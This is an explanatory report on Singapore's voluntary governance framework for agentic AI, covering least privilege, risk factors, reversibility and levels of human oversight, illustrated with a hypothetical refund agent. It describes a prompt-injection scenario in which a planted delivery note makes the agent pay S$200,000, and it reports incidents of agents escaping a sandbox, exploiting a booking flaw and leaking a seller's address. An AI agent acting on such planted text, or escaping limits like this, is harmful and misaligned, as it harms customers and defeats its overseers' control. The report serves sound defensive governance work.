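# Limiting what AI agents may do on their own: Singapore's agentic AI governance framework and least privilege

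## What the framework is and the terms it uses

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance from the government of Singapore for organisations that want to use AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to act on, while an agent connected to a shop's order and payment systems can look up the order, work out that the shop owes the customer money, and pay it.

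The framework covers the whole life of an agentic AI system. This report focuses on the first part, which deals with what an organisation should decide before the agent starts. The organisation should consider whether the job suits an agent at all, which tools, data and permissions the agent should have, and how much it may decide on its own. This approach is close to least privilege, the computer security principle that a program or user gets only the access its job requires.

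### Status and versions

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, wrote the *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). On the site that hosts the framework, IMDA says it builds the country's digital economy and is also a regulator that administers licences and codes of practice. The framework reflects both roles. IMDA wants companies to adopt agents, and it offers the guidance to help them do so with more confidence.

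The framework is for deployers, meaning organisations that use an agent, whether they built it or bought it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the framework as an extension of a general AI framework that Singapore introduced in 2020. In November 2026 IMDA and two other agencies issued a separate advisory for consumers who use personal agents. The Straits Times covered the advisory in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*.

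The framework is voluntary. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of Parliament, asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger. The ministry called the framework guidance and promised to adjust it as necessary, but was firm that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review. In July another member asked about the thresholds for regulating high-risk AI in general, and MDDI (2026) answered that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. When a third member asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence deployments, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. By October the ministry was reviewing how to strengthen its existing guidelines for agents, as Tan reported in *Existing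 guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

Deployers can ignore the framework without breaking any rule, but they must still follow ordinary law. The ministry's July reply gives the example of employers, who must meet the fair-hiring requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act whether or not they use AI tools. At the launch, a reporter asked who is liable when an agent carries out an erroneous task. Josephine Teo, the minister, thought it "too early" to say how to assign liability for the agent itself, but added that consumer protection laws apply however a company provides its service, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

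IMDA calls the framework a living document and asks companies for feedback and case studies. It launched the framework as version 1.0 on 22 January 2026. The current text, version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA updated it on 5 June without changing the number, so two slightly different documents are labelled 1.5. By early December 2026, IMDA had issued no later version. On 14 October it launched a starter kit for testing agents, which Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes as building on the framework.

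In version 1.5, IMDA added new factors for risk assessment, a passage on what can go wrong when several agents interact, and an overview of types of control. The overview distinguishes restrictions that the surrounding system enforces from those that someone only states to the model in words. Companies, including the bank OCBC, contributed accounts of their own deployments.

### The four parts

In the first part, IMDA asks organisations to assess an agent's risks and limit them before launch. The second part is about keeping people answerable for what the agent does, the third covers technical safeguards, and the fourth helps the people who use the agent to do so responsibly. IMDA's worked example from May 2026 applies each part to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that acts as a personal assistant through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw's makers launched it with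 limited security controls.

Under the first part, IMDA advises organisations to keep OpenClaw away from mission-critical systems and devices that hold sensitive data, and to set up several agents with narrow rules instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Under the second, organisations should match the agent's autonomy to the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the task. They should also enforce human approval through the system where they can, because the agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Under the third, engineers tighten OpenClaw's permissive default settings, try disallowed actions to test the restrictions, and log what the agent does. The fourth part is staff training.

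The four parts overlap. An organisation that decides under the first part to limit an agent's freedom needs the approval points of the second and the engineering of the third to enforce that decision. IMDA describes the four parts as an iterative process in which, if monitoring reveals an anomaly after launch, the organisation should reassess the risk and tighten the limits if necessary.

### The parts of an agent

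IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. It instead describes the features agents commonly share, which are some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user-defined goal. The framework covers only agents built on generative models, usually large language models, and not the much older software agents that follow fixed rules.

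IMDA breaks an agent down into eight components. Three of them, the model, instructions and memory, are also found in a simple chatbot. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent's model interprets the customer's message and generates a response. Its instructions, typically a system prompt, are written in ordinary language and set out its role and how it should behave. Its memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from outside sources, such as the shop's returns policy.

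Planning, tools and protocols turn this into an agent. The model has usually been trained to plan, so it can produce a series of steps, such as finding the order, checking the date and paying the refund. A tool is a function the agent can call to act on another system, in this case to query the order database or make a payment. One agent can also be a tool for another, as when a supervising agent calls on a specialist. Protocols are standard formats for these exchanges. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other.

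Version 1.5 added controls and logging to the list. Controls come in three main kinds. Access controls set what the agent may see, use or change, so the refund agent might be allowed to read orders but never card numbers. Guardrails monitor the agent's behaviour and can stop an action that looks unsafe or seems to conflict with what the user wanted. Human approvals hold an action, perhaps any refund above a set amount, until a person agrees to it. Logging records what the agent did and decided, so staff can find faults and trace responsibility.

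The language model is only one of the eight components. It can output a request for a payment, but other software makes the payment and can block the request. A deployer can therefore limit what an agent does without being able to predict the model's output.

Many systems use several agents, which work in sequence, under a supervisor, or side by side with hand-offs between them. IMDA sees an advantage in this for setting limits, because each agent can have its own small set of tools and permissions, while a single agent doing the whole job would need all of them.

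### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA uses two terms to describe what an agent can do. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, as determined by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

An agent's action-space depends mostly on which systems it can reach and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. Sandboxed tools give it the narrowest reach. They run in a closed-off environment and cannot affect any other system, and an agent might use one to run code or analyse data. Internal systems, such as the organisation's own databases, come next. External systems belong to third parties, and the agent reaches them through interfaces those parties have defined. The refund agent needs only read access to look up an order, but it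 needs write access to change one.

Neither distinction guarantees safety. A sandbox limits an agent only if the agent can't escape it, and Chee recalls that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a software repository. An agent with read-only access can't alter data, but it can still disclose it. If the agent also has a way to send data outside, an attacker can plant text in something it reads, and the agent may mistake that text for an instruction to send the data out. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

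The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to the width of its action-space. A computer-use agent has essentially one tool, a computer with a browser. It scrolls, clicks and types as a person would, and does not depend on functions that a developer has defined in advance. It can do whatever a person could do at the same machine, so its action-space is wider than that of an agent with twenty narrow functions, whose twenty kinds of action the deployer can list.

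An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure (SOP), a fixed sequence of steps, has few choices at each stage, while one told to use its own judgment can make its own plan. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who at most audits actions afterwards. IMDA says most business systems are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

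Action-space and autonomy can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees directory listings; needs approval to read a specific file; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed SOP, or both |
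| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems; has no write access and cannot reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests, and deploys features and fixes on its own |

The mixed cells show two ways to limit an agent. The agent at the bottom left chooses which files to read, and nobody approves its steps, but it cannot change any code. The agent at the top right has tools that could do real damage, but a person or a procedure restrains how it uses them. A deployer who finds constant approvals too burdensome can instead remove some of an agent's tools and let it work undisturbed with the rest.

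The illustration is a little less precise than the definitions. The action-space does not stay constant down a column, since the agent at the bottom right can deploy software and the one above it apparently cannot. More seriously, the top right cell treats human approval and a fixed SOP as interchangeable, although two agents in that cell could be under very different degrees of restraint. An agent cannot skip approval if the system blocks each step until someone approves it, but it may depart from an SOP that exists only as text in its instructions, and it still has every tool it needs to do so.

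### Five kinds of harm

IMDA regards the underlying risks of agents as familiar. Agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and those of language models, including the tendency to make things up, but the faults appear in different places. A model that misreads the user's intent produces a plan that works against that intent. An agent can call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input. A connection to an unvetted tool server can carry code that steals the user's data.

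The framework lists five harmful results:

- Erroneous actions are plain mistakes, as when an agent books an appointment for the wrong date. If the appointment is a medical one, the patient's health may suffer.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope. A case that Chee reports seems to fit: an agent in Australia, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist.
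- Biased or unfair actions include favouring some vendors over others in procurement without good reason.
- Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data. They need no attacker, since an agent may simply fail to recognise that something is sensitive. Meta's Muse agent, also according to Chee, shared the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge.
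- Disruption of connected systems covers cases such as an agent deleting a codebase that is in live use, or flooding an outside service with requests.

A smaller action-space does not reduce all of these risks equally. An agent without write access cannot delete the codebase, but a scheduling agent needs write access to the calendar, and that permission alone lets it book the wrong day. Similarly, a procurement agent that can only rank bids can still rank them unfairly. Because the access these jobs require is enough to cause such errors and bias, a deployer has to address them by limiting the agent's autonomy, testing it, or choosing which jobs to give it.

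Speed makes each of the five worse. A mistake can also spread. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure at the start of a supply chain, and later steps rely on it and reorder far too much or too little. More can go wrong when several agents interact. A customer support agent may offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks those refunds, and pricing agents at rival firms may settle on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA says the extent to which multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk is still under study.

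Human supervision during operation can catch only some of this. Agents act faster than oversight mechanisms can reliably detect and stop unauthorised actions, and people who must constantly approve actions grow tired of alerts and start to trust the machine too readily. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so deployers depend a good deal on the limits they set beforehand.

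## How deployers are told to assess risk before deployment

IMDA asks deployers to assess the risk of a proposed agent before they set its limits, partly because the assessment may show that an agent should not do the job at all. Section 2.1.1 of version 1.5 treats risk as a function of likelihood (the probability that something goes wrong) and impact (how severe the harm would be). IMDA lists five factors that affect each, says the lists are not exhaustive, and tells deployers to weigh the risk against the benefits.

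In an invented example, the online shop's refund agent reads orders, emails customers and pays refunds. It will pay 100 refunds a day, averaging S$40, and the shop expects 1% of them, or one a day, to be wrong. If wrong refunds also average S$40 and the shop never gets the money back, its expected loss is S$40 a day, or S$14,600 a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternatives. If the shop's clerks also get one refund in a hundred wrong, the agent doesn't increase the loss. Ordinary software might do better than either. In version 1.5, IMDA added that not every use case suits an agent and that deterministic workflows, programs that follow the same fixed rules every time, may serve some better. If a customer has returned an unopened item within 30 days, a few lines of code can check the date and pay the refund. The shop needs a language model only when a request needs interpretation,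 such as a complaint that a parcel arrived damaged. IMDA offers no test for which tasks suit fixed rules, but a deployer can ask whether it could write down all the rules in advance, in which case an agent would mostly add uncertainty.

### How much damage a failure could do

Mistakes are more acceptable in some jobs than in others. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions, where accuracy matters a great deal, with one that summarises internal meetings. Version 1.5 also tells deployers to consider how many business processes the agent supports and how critical they are. The refund agent handles money, but usually in small sums, and only one process depends on it.

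Access to sensitive data matters because an agent can leak only the data it can access. Persistent memory increases the risk because it can carry personal details from one session into another. The refund agent has access to names, addresses and purchase histories. If it remembered past conversations, it could mention one customer's order in an email to another customer.

An agent with access to external systems can send data to outsiders or overload their services with requests. Risk also depends on the range of actions an agent can take. The refund agent has only three tools, but two of them let it act outside the shop.

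The remaining impact factor, reversibility, is harder to judge than the others and is discussed separately later in this section.

### How likely a failure is

IMDA counts autonomy as a likelihood factor because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a standard operating procedure. The entry for autonomy covers only whether the agent defines its own workflow and omits human involvement, the other half of IMDA's definition. A shop whose staff check refunds before payment should also take those checks into account, since they lower the chance that an error becomes a loss.

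Complex tasks involve more steps, or more analysis at each step. IMDA contrasts a simpler task, extracting action points from a meeting transcript, with a more complex one, applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

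Access to external systems is in both the impact and likelihood lists. It affects impact through what the agent sends out, and likelihood through what it takes in, because text from the open web or from strangers exposes the agent to prompt injection and other attacks. The refund agent emails customers and reads their replies, so an attacker can email it an instruction and receive stolen data in its reply.

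Version 1.0 had only these three likelihood factors. IMDA added two in version 1.5, one of which is whether an external party provides or operates the agent. IMDA's reason is that the deployer may have little visibility into a vendor's agent and little control over it. This differs from the reasons for the other factors, because a vendor's agent may well make fewer mistakes than one the shop built itself, but the shop has less basis for estimating how many and less power to fix the cause. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* also lists the management of third-party agents among the new best practices. The law firm's head of technology law contributed to the update.

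The other new factor is the system's overall complexity, since several interacting agents are harder to predict than a single agent working through a sequence of steps.

### Reversibility

The reversibility factor is whether the deployer can easily undo an agent's changes to data or systems. In version 1.0, IMDA illustrated it with an agent that schedules meetings and one that sends emails to outside parties. Version 1.5 adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers downstream obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

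The addition is important because a deployer can restore its own records and still be bound by what the agent did. Suppose the refund agent emails a customer and promises S$400 instead of S$40. Staff can correct the shop's records, but the customer has the promise in writing and may be entitled to hold the shop to it. So the deployer needs to know whether it can technically undo the change, and whether anyone outside the business has gained a right or acted because of it.

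The same distinction explains IMDA's two examples. Moving a rescheduled meeting back to its original time causes little trouble if nobody has acted on the change. Once someone has booked a flight, the calendar entry is still easy to edit, but the fare may be lost. An action can therefore become harder to reverse with time. An email may be hard to reverse from the start, because the recipient may read it, forward it or rely on it before the sender can send a correction.

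The definition of reversibility fits data disclosure badly. An agent that reveals a customer's address modifies no record, so a deployer who applies the wording strictly would not consider reversibility, even though nobody can make the recipient forget the address. The shop can change a leaked password, but it cannot change a customer's medical history or past purchases. IMDA partly covers this through its separate factor for sensitive data, and its email example suggests a broader meaning than the definition states. A deployer would do better to treat any disclosure outside the organisation as irreversible, even when the agent has only read access to the database.

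IMDA also uses reversibility in its advice on human oversight, where irreversible actions are among the checkpoints that may require a person's approval. Its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The refund agent routinely does the last two, so a shop that applied the examples literally would have someone approve 100 payments and at least as many emails. In its response to a government draft on agent security, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2025) asked how organisations can determine what oversight is "adequate" for irreversible decisions.

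The limits that IMDA lists cover the agent's access to tools and systems, its autonomy, and its area of impact. They don't include reversibility, but a deployer can often make an irreversible action reversible. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before the money leaves, or have the agent save its emails as drafts that go out at the end of the day. The delay helps only if someone, or other software, looks for errors in the meantime, but staff could then pick out the suspicious cases without having to approve every one.

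### What the average loss hides

The expected loss of S$40 a day assumes that errors occur one at a time and at random, but software errors often come in batches. If the shop changes its returns policy and the agent misreads the new version, the agent may get every refund wrong until somebody notices, costing up to S$4,000 a day.

An attacker could do far more damage. Suppose the agent pays refunds from an account that holds S$200,000, with no cap on payouts. Someone who hijacked the agent could empty the account, and the loss would equal more than 13 years of ordinary errors. The 1% error rate doesn't measure how likely this is, because it describes the agent's performance with honest customers.

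If the shop puts the chance of the theft at 1% a year, including it raises the average loss by only S$2,000 a year, or about S$5.50 a day. A manager who saw only the total of S$45.50 a day would not know that the shop could lose S$200,000 in an afternoon. If the shop could not survive such a loss, the average is the wrong basis for the decision.

### Threat modelling and taint tracing

IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which a deployer works out the specific steps an attacker might take to compromise the system. It names three common threats to agents. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on. In tool misuse, an attacker gets the agent to use its legitimate tools for harm. In privilege compromise, an attacker gains or exploits permissions they should not have. Threat modelling produces a set of concrete scenarios, which the deployer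 should update regularly.

In one possible scenario for the shop, an attacker orders a cheap item and writes in the delivery notes field that a manager has approved a refund of S$200,000. The attacker then asks for a refund. The agent reads the note, mistakes it for an instruction and pays the S$200,000.

Taint tracing is a way to find such routes. The deployer maps all the workflows in the system and follows untrusted data through them. The delivery note is tainted because a stranger wrote it. The taint passes to the order database that stores the note, then to the agent that reads it, and then to whatever the agent produces next, including the refund amount, the email to the customer and any entry in the agent's memory. The deployer should consider a control wherever a tainted path ends in a sensitive action.

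IMDA contrasts an internal knowledge base, maintained by trusted teams, with the untrusted web. The exercise can correct the mistake of grouping the shop's order database with the knowledge base. A quick reading of the risk factors might encourage that mistake because the shop's own staff maintain the database, but customers wrote part of what it contains.

Taint tracing is less precise for a language model than for conventional software. A conventional program might use the delivery note only to print a label, and an engineer can check this in the code. A model processes the note together with all its other input, and nobody can reliably tell which words influenced its output. A cautious deployer therefore has to treat everything the agent produces after reading the note as tainted, so the map still helps locate risks but rarely establishes that a path is safe.

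For detailed instructions, IMDA refers deployers to a draft by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). CSA published the final version, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on 17 June, twelve days after the last update to version 1.5. This addendum to CSA's guidelines on securing AI systems explains how to map an agent's workflows to find points an attacker could exploit, and applies the method to cases such as coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

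Threat modelling takes skill and time, and a small company is unlikely to have anyone who can do it well. In its response to the draft, AmChamSG asked how companies should identify tainted flows without building entirely new, resource-intensive systems. It also asked how to define trust and criticality, which vary with a company's industry and size. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) make a similar complaint about security frameworks that rely on threat modelling, which they consider highly complex, especially for developers without cybersecurity training.

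### GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

IMDA does not explain how to turn ten factors and a set of attack scenarios into a decision. It gives no weights, scores, or threshold above which a deployer should hold back. This matters most when the factors conflict, as they often do. Suppose one agent can read every customer's record but change nothing, while another can pay refunds of up to S$40 but sees no personal data. The first is worse on sensitive data and the second is worse on scope and reversibility, so a deployer cannot tell from the lists alone which is riskier.

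A deployer also can't simply count the factors that indicate higher risk, because the factors overlap. External access appears twice, and IMDA notes that other factors, such as a complex task and greater autonomy, can combine to make a system complex. An autonomous agent with a hard task could therefore be rated as riskier on three factors for what is largely one problem.

Khoo and colleagues describe a more detailed method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Two of the three work at GovTech, the agency that develops Singapore's digital government services. IMDA cites the framework as one source for its breakdown of an agent's components. The framework is meant for central teams that oversee many agents, because Khoo and colleagues think a separate in-depth assessment of each agent would be unsustainable.

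The method starts from an agent's capabilities, the kinds of action it can take by itself. It lists thirteen, including running code, searching the internet and making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues assess capabilities rather than individual tools because many search tools allow the same action, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub allows several.

The deployer looks up the agent's capabilities, its components and the design of the system around it in a register of risks. Each risk has a source, a resulting harm and one of three types of failure: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For the refund agent, one risk would be that an attacker steals money by manipulating its capability for business transactions. To keep the register manageable, Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks that academic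 research or industry cases support.

Next, the deployer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The impact score depends on the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. The likelihood score depends on factors such as how easily someone could repeat an attack and how much access it requires. The deployer sets a minimum score on each scale, based on its appetite for risk, and must apply controls to the risks that meet those thresholds. The register links each risk to specific controls. Deployers must adopt the basic controls as written and may adapt the standard ones. A further set is recommended for high-risk systems.

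Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One, called Researcher, searches the web and compiles reports. The other, Vibe Coder, lets people without technical training build simple web apps, which it deploys to a staging environment for testing.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the register that apply | 38 | 48 |
| Threshold for impact | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold for likelihood | 4 | 3 |
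| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

The 10 risks that remain for Researcher lead to 17 controls, which give a developer a definite list of things to do that IMDA's factors alone do not provide. The comparison between the agents is less informative because Vibe Coder has riskier capabilities and its hypothetical owner also sets a lower threshold for likelihood, and the totals do not show how much each contributes to the difference.

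The scores also depend a good deal on judgment. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood that Vibe Coder will overwrite or delete a database at 4 out of 5 because the coding tool Replit had failed in this way, but they call such failures relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another assessor could reasonably choose 2, which would put the risk below the threshold. The examples don't show that the method makes agents safer, since both agents are invented and the paper leaves empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work.

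### The case for flexibility and its cost

There are good reasons not to set the same weights and thresholds for everyone. A loss of S$200,000 could close a small shop but would barely affect a multinational retailer. Khoo and colleagues make the same point about a small manufacturer, a multinational in finance and a government body. Fixed numbers would also require data on how often agents fail at particular jobs, which would quickly go out of date as the models change. Thresholds are hard to get right even in theory, as Khoo and colleagues say of a proposal by Zeynep Engin and David Hand to add controls whenever a system crosses certain levels of authority or autonomy. They find the idea appealing, but say it depends on measuring authority and autonomy accurately.

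Businesses value the freedom too. AmChamSG welcomed that the security addendum was not mandatory and warned against overly prescriptive rules. Rajah & Tann recommend that companies compare their own practices with the case studies in version 1.5 and adapt them to their circumstances. In one of those studies, Dayos devised its own way of scoring IT tickets.

The drawback is that two deployers can assess the same agent and reach different answers. Suppose two shops have identical refund agents, each with access to S$200,000, and both use GovTech's method with a likelihood threshold of 4. Both rate the impact of a hijacking at 5. The more cautious shop also rates the likelihood at 5, because anyone who can place an order can attempt an attack. Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through malicious websites the same rating, partly because the attacker needs no access to the system. The other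 shop rates the likelihood at 3 because it has never heard of such an attack on a business like its own. If a risk must meet both thresholds, as the worked examples suggest, the cautious shop has to add controls and the other does not. The method can therefore exclude rare but ruinous events, which the average loss also hides.

A customer cannot tell which shop made the better judgment. This matters because a shop that sets a high threshold for data leaks is accepting a risk on behalf of its customers, who have no say. The shop may also have a commercial reason to choose low scores, since it does not have to pay to control risks below the threshold.

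The European Union's AI Act limits deployers' freedom to judge risk themselves by sorting AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Singapore's framework has no such classification and instead describes types of harm. Legal tiers make it more likely that two companies with the same use case will face the same duties. But the tiers depend largely on what a system is for, so they would not distinguish a refund agent with access to S$200,000 from one with access to S$200.

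IMDA could keep its flexible approach and still make assessments easier to compare by asking deployers to record how they rated each factor, why, and the largest loss they considered possible. Section 2.1.1 contains no such request. An auditor or business partner could then at least see that one shop had considered the S$200,000 and the other had not.

### Residual risk

Some risk will remain whatever mitigation measures a deployer takes. IMDA calls this residual risk and says the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable, but again gives no figure for what is tolerable. If the risk is too high, Khoo and colleagues say, the deployer must add further measures until it falls to an acceptable level.

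They identify two common sources of risk. Controls may be weak, as when a filter trained on past prompt injections misses a new one. Capabilities can also combine to create a risk that neither poses alone. The refund agent, for example, can read customer data in orders and send emails, so it could leak that data. An agent with only one of these capabilities could not, so a shop that assessed each separately could miss the danger.

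Residual risk is also hard to measure before launch. The shop's 1% error rate is an assumption until the shop has tested the agent. If the agent handles 100 trial refunds without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. At 3%, ordinary errors would cost S$120 a day, three times the original estimate. Supporting a figure of 1% would take about 300 trials without a mistake, and even those would not measure the risk from attacks unless the testers had included some. The shop should therefore expect to revise its estimate once the agent is in use, and to repeat the assessment when it adds a tool or the vendor changes the model.

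## How autonomy is meant to fit the use case

After assessing an agent's risk, a deployer must decide how much the agent may do without asking anyone. It can set this limit through the agent's instructions and through human involvement, and can adjust each separately. For example, a shop could give its refund agent a strict procedure and let it run without approval, or let it plan freely but have an employee approve each step.

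### Standard operating procedures

Under its SOP, the refund agent might have to find the order, check the delivery date, compare the request with the returns policy, work out the amount and only then pay. If the shop told the agent to use its own judgment instead, the agent might skip the date check for a loyal customer or offer a voucher.

IMDA recommends standard operating procedures (SOPs) for process-driven tasks, where organisations already use them to make work more consistent. It cites Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, which built an agent framework around SOPs. An agent may depart from an SOP that exists only in its prompt, so IMDA considers it more robust to build the sequence of steps into the workflow. For example, the shop's payment software could block payment until the date check has returned a result.

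A standard operating procedure (SOP) covers only the cases its writer foresaw. Suppose a customer wants to keep a scratched table and get half the money back. An SOP that mentions only full refunds gives the agent no correct next step, so it should also tell the agent to pass any request it doesn't cover to a person. SOPs are most useful when the deployer knows the order of the steps but some steps, such as reading a complaint, need interpretation.

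### Four modes of human involvement

IMDA bases its four modes on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

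| IMDA's mode | What the person does | Closest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Operator |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment; can take over or pause the agent at any time | Collaborator, consultant |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Approver |
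| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit actions afterwards | Observer |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels by asking the same agent at each one to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the research and asks the agent for summaries or search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over its share. A consultant lets the agent plan and carry out the research but gives it feedback along the way. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

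IMDA's second mode merges two of these roles: the collaborator, who can take over the agent's work, and the consultant, who may only be able to pause it and request changes. The difference matters if the refund agent gets stuck while a customer is waiting, because a clerk who can only send it comments cannot finish the refund. The lowest levels also differ, since the operator does the planning, while in IMDA's first mode the agent can plan the whole job as long as a person approves each action.

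IMDA's modes specify a human, but Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent with an approver might still have no human supervision.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In their essay, Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools let it do, a concept close to IMDA's action-space. In their example, an agent can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

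A better model is therefore not in itself a reason for a deployer to remove approvals. But some papers define autonomy differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which it still reaches a chosen success rate. By that definition, a better model is more autonomous even if a person approves everything it does. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes scales based on the tasks a system can perform, the role of the AI, and the role of the user. On one of these scales, "consultant" means the AI advises a person, while Feng and colleagues use it to mean a person advises the AI. A deployer whose vendor advertises "level 3 autonomy" should ask which scale the vendor is using.

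The model's capability still limits how much autonomy is sensible. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a task may need human approval with a weaker model but be safe to delegate to a stronger one, which makes fewer errors.

An agent's autonomy is also hard to measure separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then increase the amount of human help until it reaches a target success rate. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level. An agent could need a lot of help because its developer made it ask for approval or because it isn't very good at the tasks, and a deployer couldn't tell which from the level alone.

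### The rule that IMDA implies

In the framework, IMDA uses four versions of a software engineering agent to illustrate possible combinations of autonomy and action-space, but it does not say when a deployer should choose each one. Feng and colleagues give somewhat more guidance, although they call their sketches descriptive rather than prescriptive. They consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver level ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions.

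IMDA's separate document on OpenClaw, *Case Study* (2026), comes closest to stating a rule. It suggests "graduated autonomy", in which agents fully automate low-risk activities but need human oversight or explicit approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones. A workable rule would combine this with the advice on SOPs, so that deployers also impose a fixed procedure where they already know the process.

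The rule is awkward for actions that are irreversible but trivial, such as a S$40 refund. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, yet its third mode lets an agent pay up to a set amount without asking. For small payments, the third mode makes more sense than the rule, because the shop can easily bear a permanent loss of S$40. IMDA does not suggest an amount, so each deployer has to decide how large an irreversible loss it can accept.

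Whether an action needs approval can also depend on context. IMDA lists atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, as a reason to require approval. A S$40 refund might similarly need approval if it is the customer's tenth that week.

### A circular step in the assessment

IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in risk, so a deployer has to know how autonomous an agent will be before assessing its risk. But under the rule above, the deployer uses that risk to decide how autonomous the agent should be. Suppose the shop finds that unsupervised refunds are too risky and adds approvals. It then repeats the assessment, finds the risk low, and concludes that a low-risk agent doesn't need approvals, but removing them would raise the risk again.

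One solution is to judge the potential damage before deciding how much autonomy the agent gets. This is possible because none of IMDA's impact factors depends on whether a person approves the action. Safin and Balta similarly distinguish whether an action needs approval, which the deployer decides, from whether it can be undone, which depends on the action itself. The shop can therefore rate a S$5,000 refund as serious before choosing a mode. Dayos took this approach, scoring its IT tickets before setting the agent's autonomy.

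The shop still has to estimate how likely an error is, which depends on the mode. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), offers a procedure for this. The paper distinguishes five levels of capability from five levels of permitted autonomy. The agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could be given. The deployer asks whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if not, considers a lower one. If even the lowest level is too risky, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it. This avoids circular reasoning because every risk estimate is for a stated level of autonomy. The shop would find that the risk is acceptable only for supervised refunds, and it would have no reason to reconsider unsupervised ones.

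The procedure gives an order for the decisions but no standard for making them. Zheng and colleagues leave organisations to judge whether the risk is acceptable through their existing risk process. A lower level of autonomy may also be less safe than it appears, because reviewers who have seen an agent get hundreds of cases right may stop checking properly.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) instead uses autonomy only as an input to a risk rating. It sorts agents into three risk tiers using the levels of Feng and colleagues and scores on twelve other dimensions. An agent is automatically high-risk if it is at the observer level or gets the top score on one of the twelve dimensions. The refund agent would get the top score for its potential scale of harm because it deals with the public. It would stay high-risk even if the shop approved every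 action, so the shop could use the tier to decide how strict its controls should be, but not to choose a mode.

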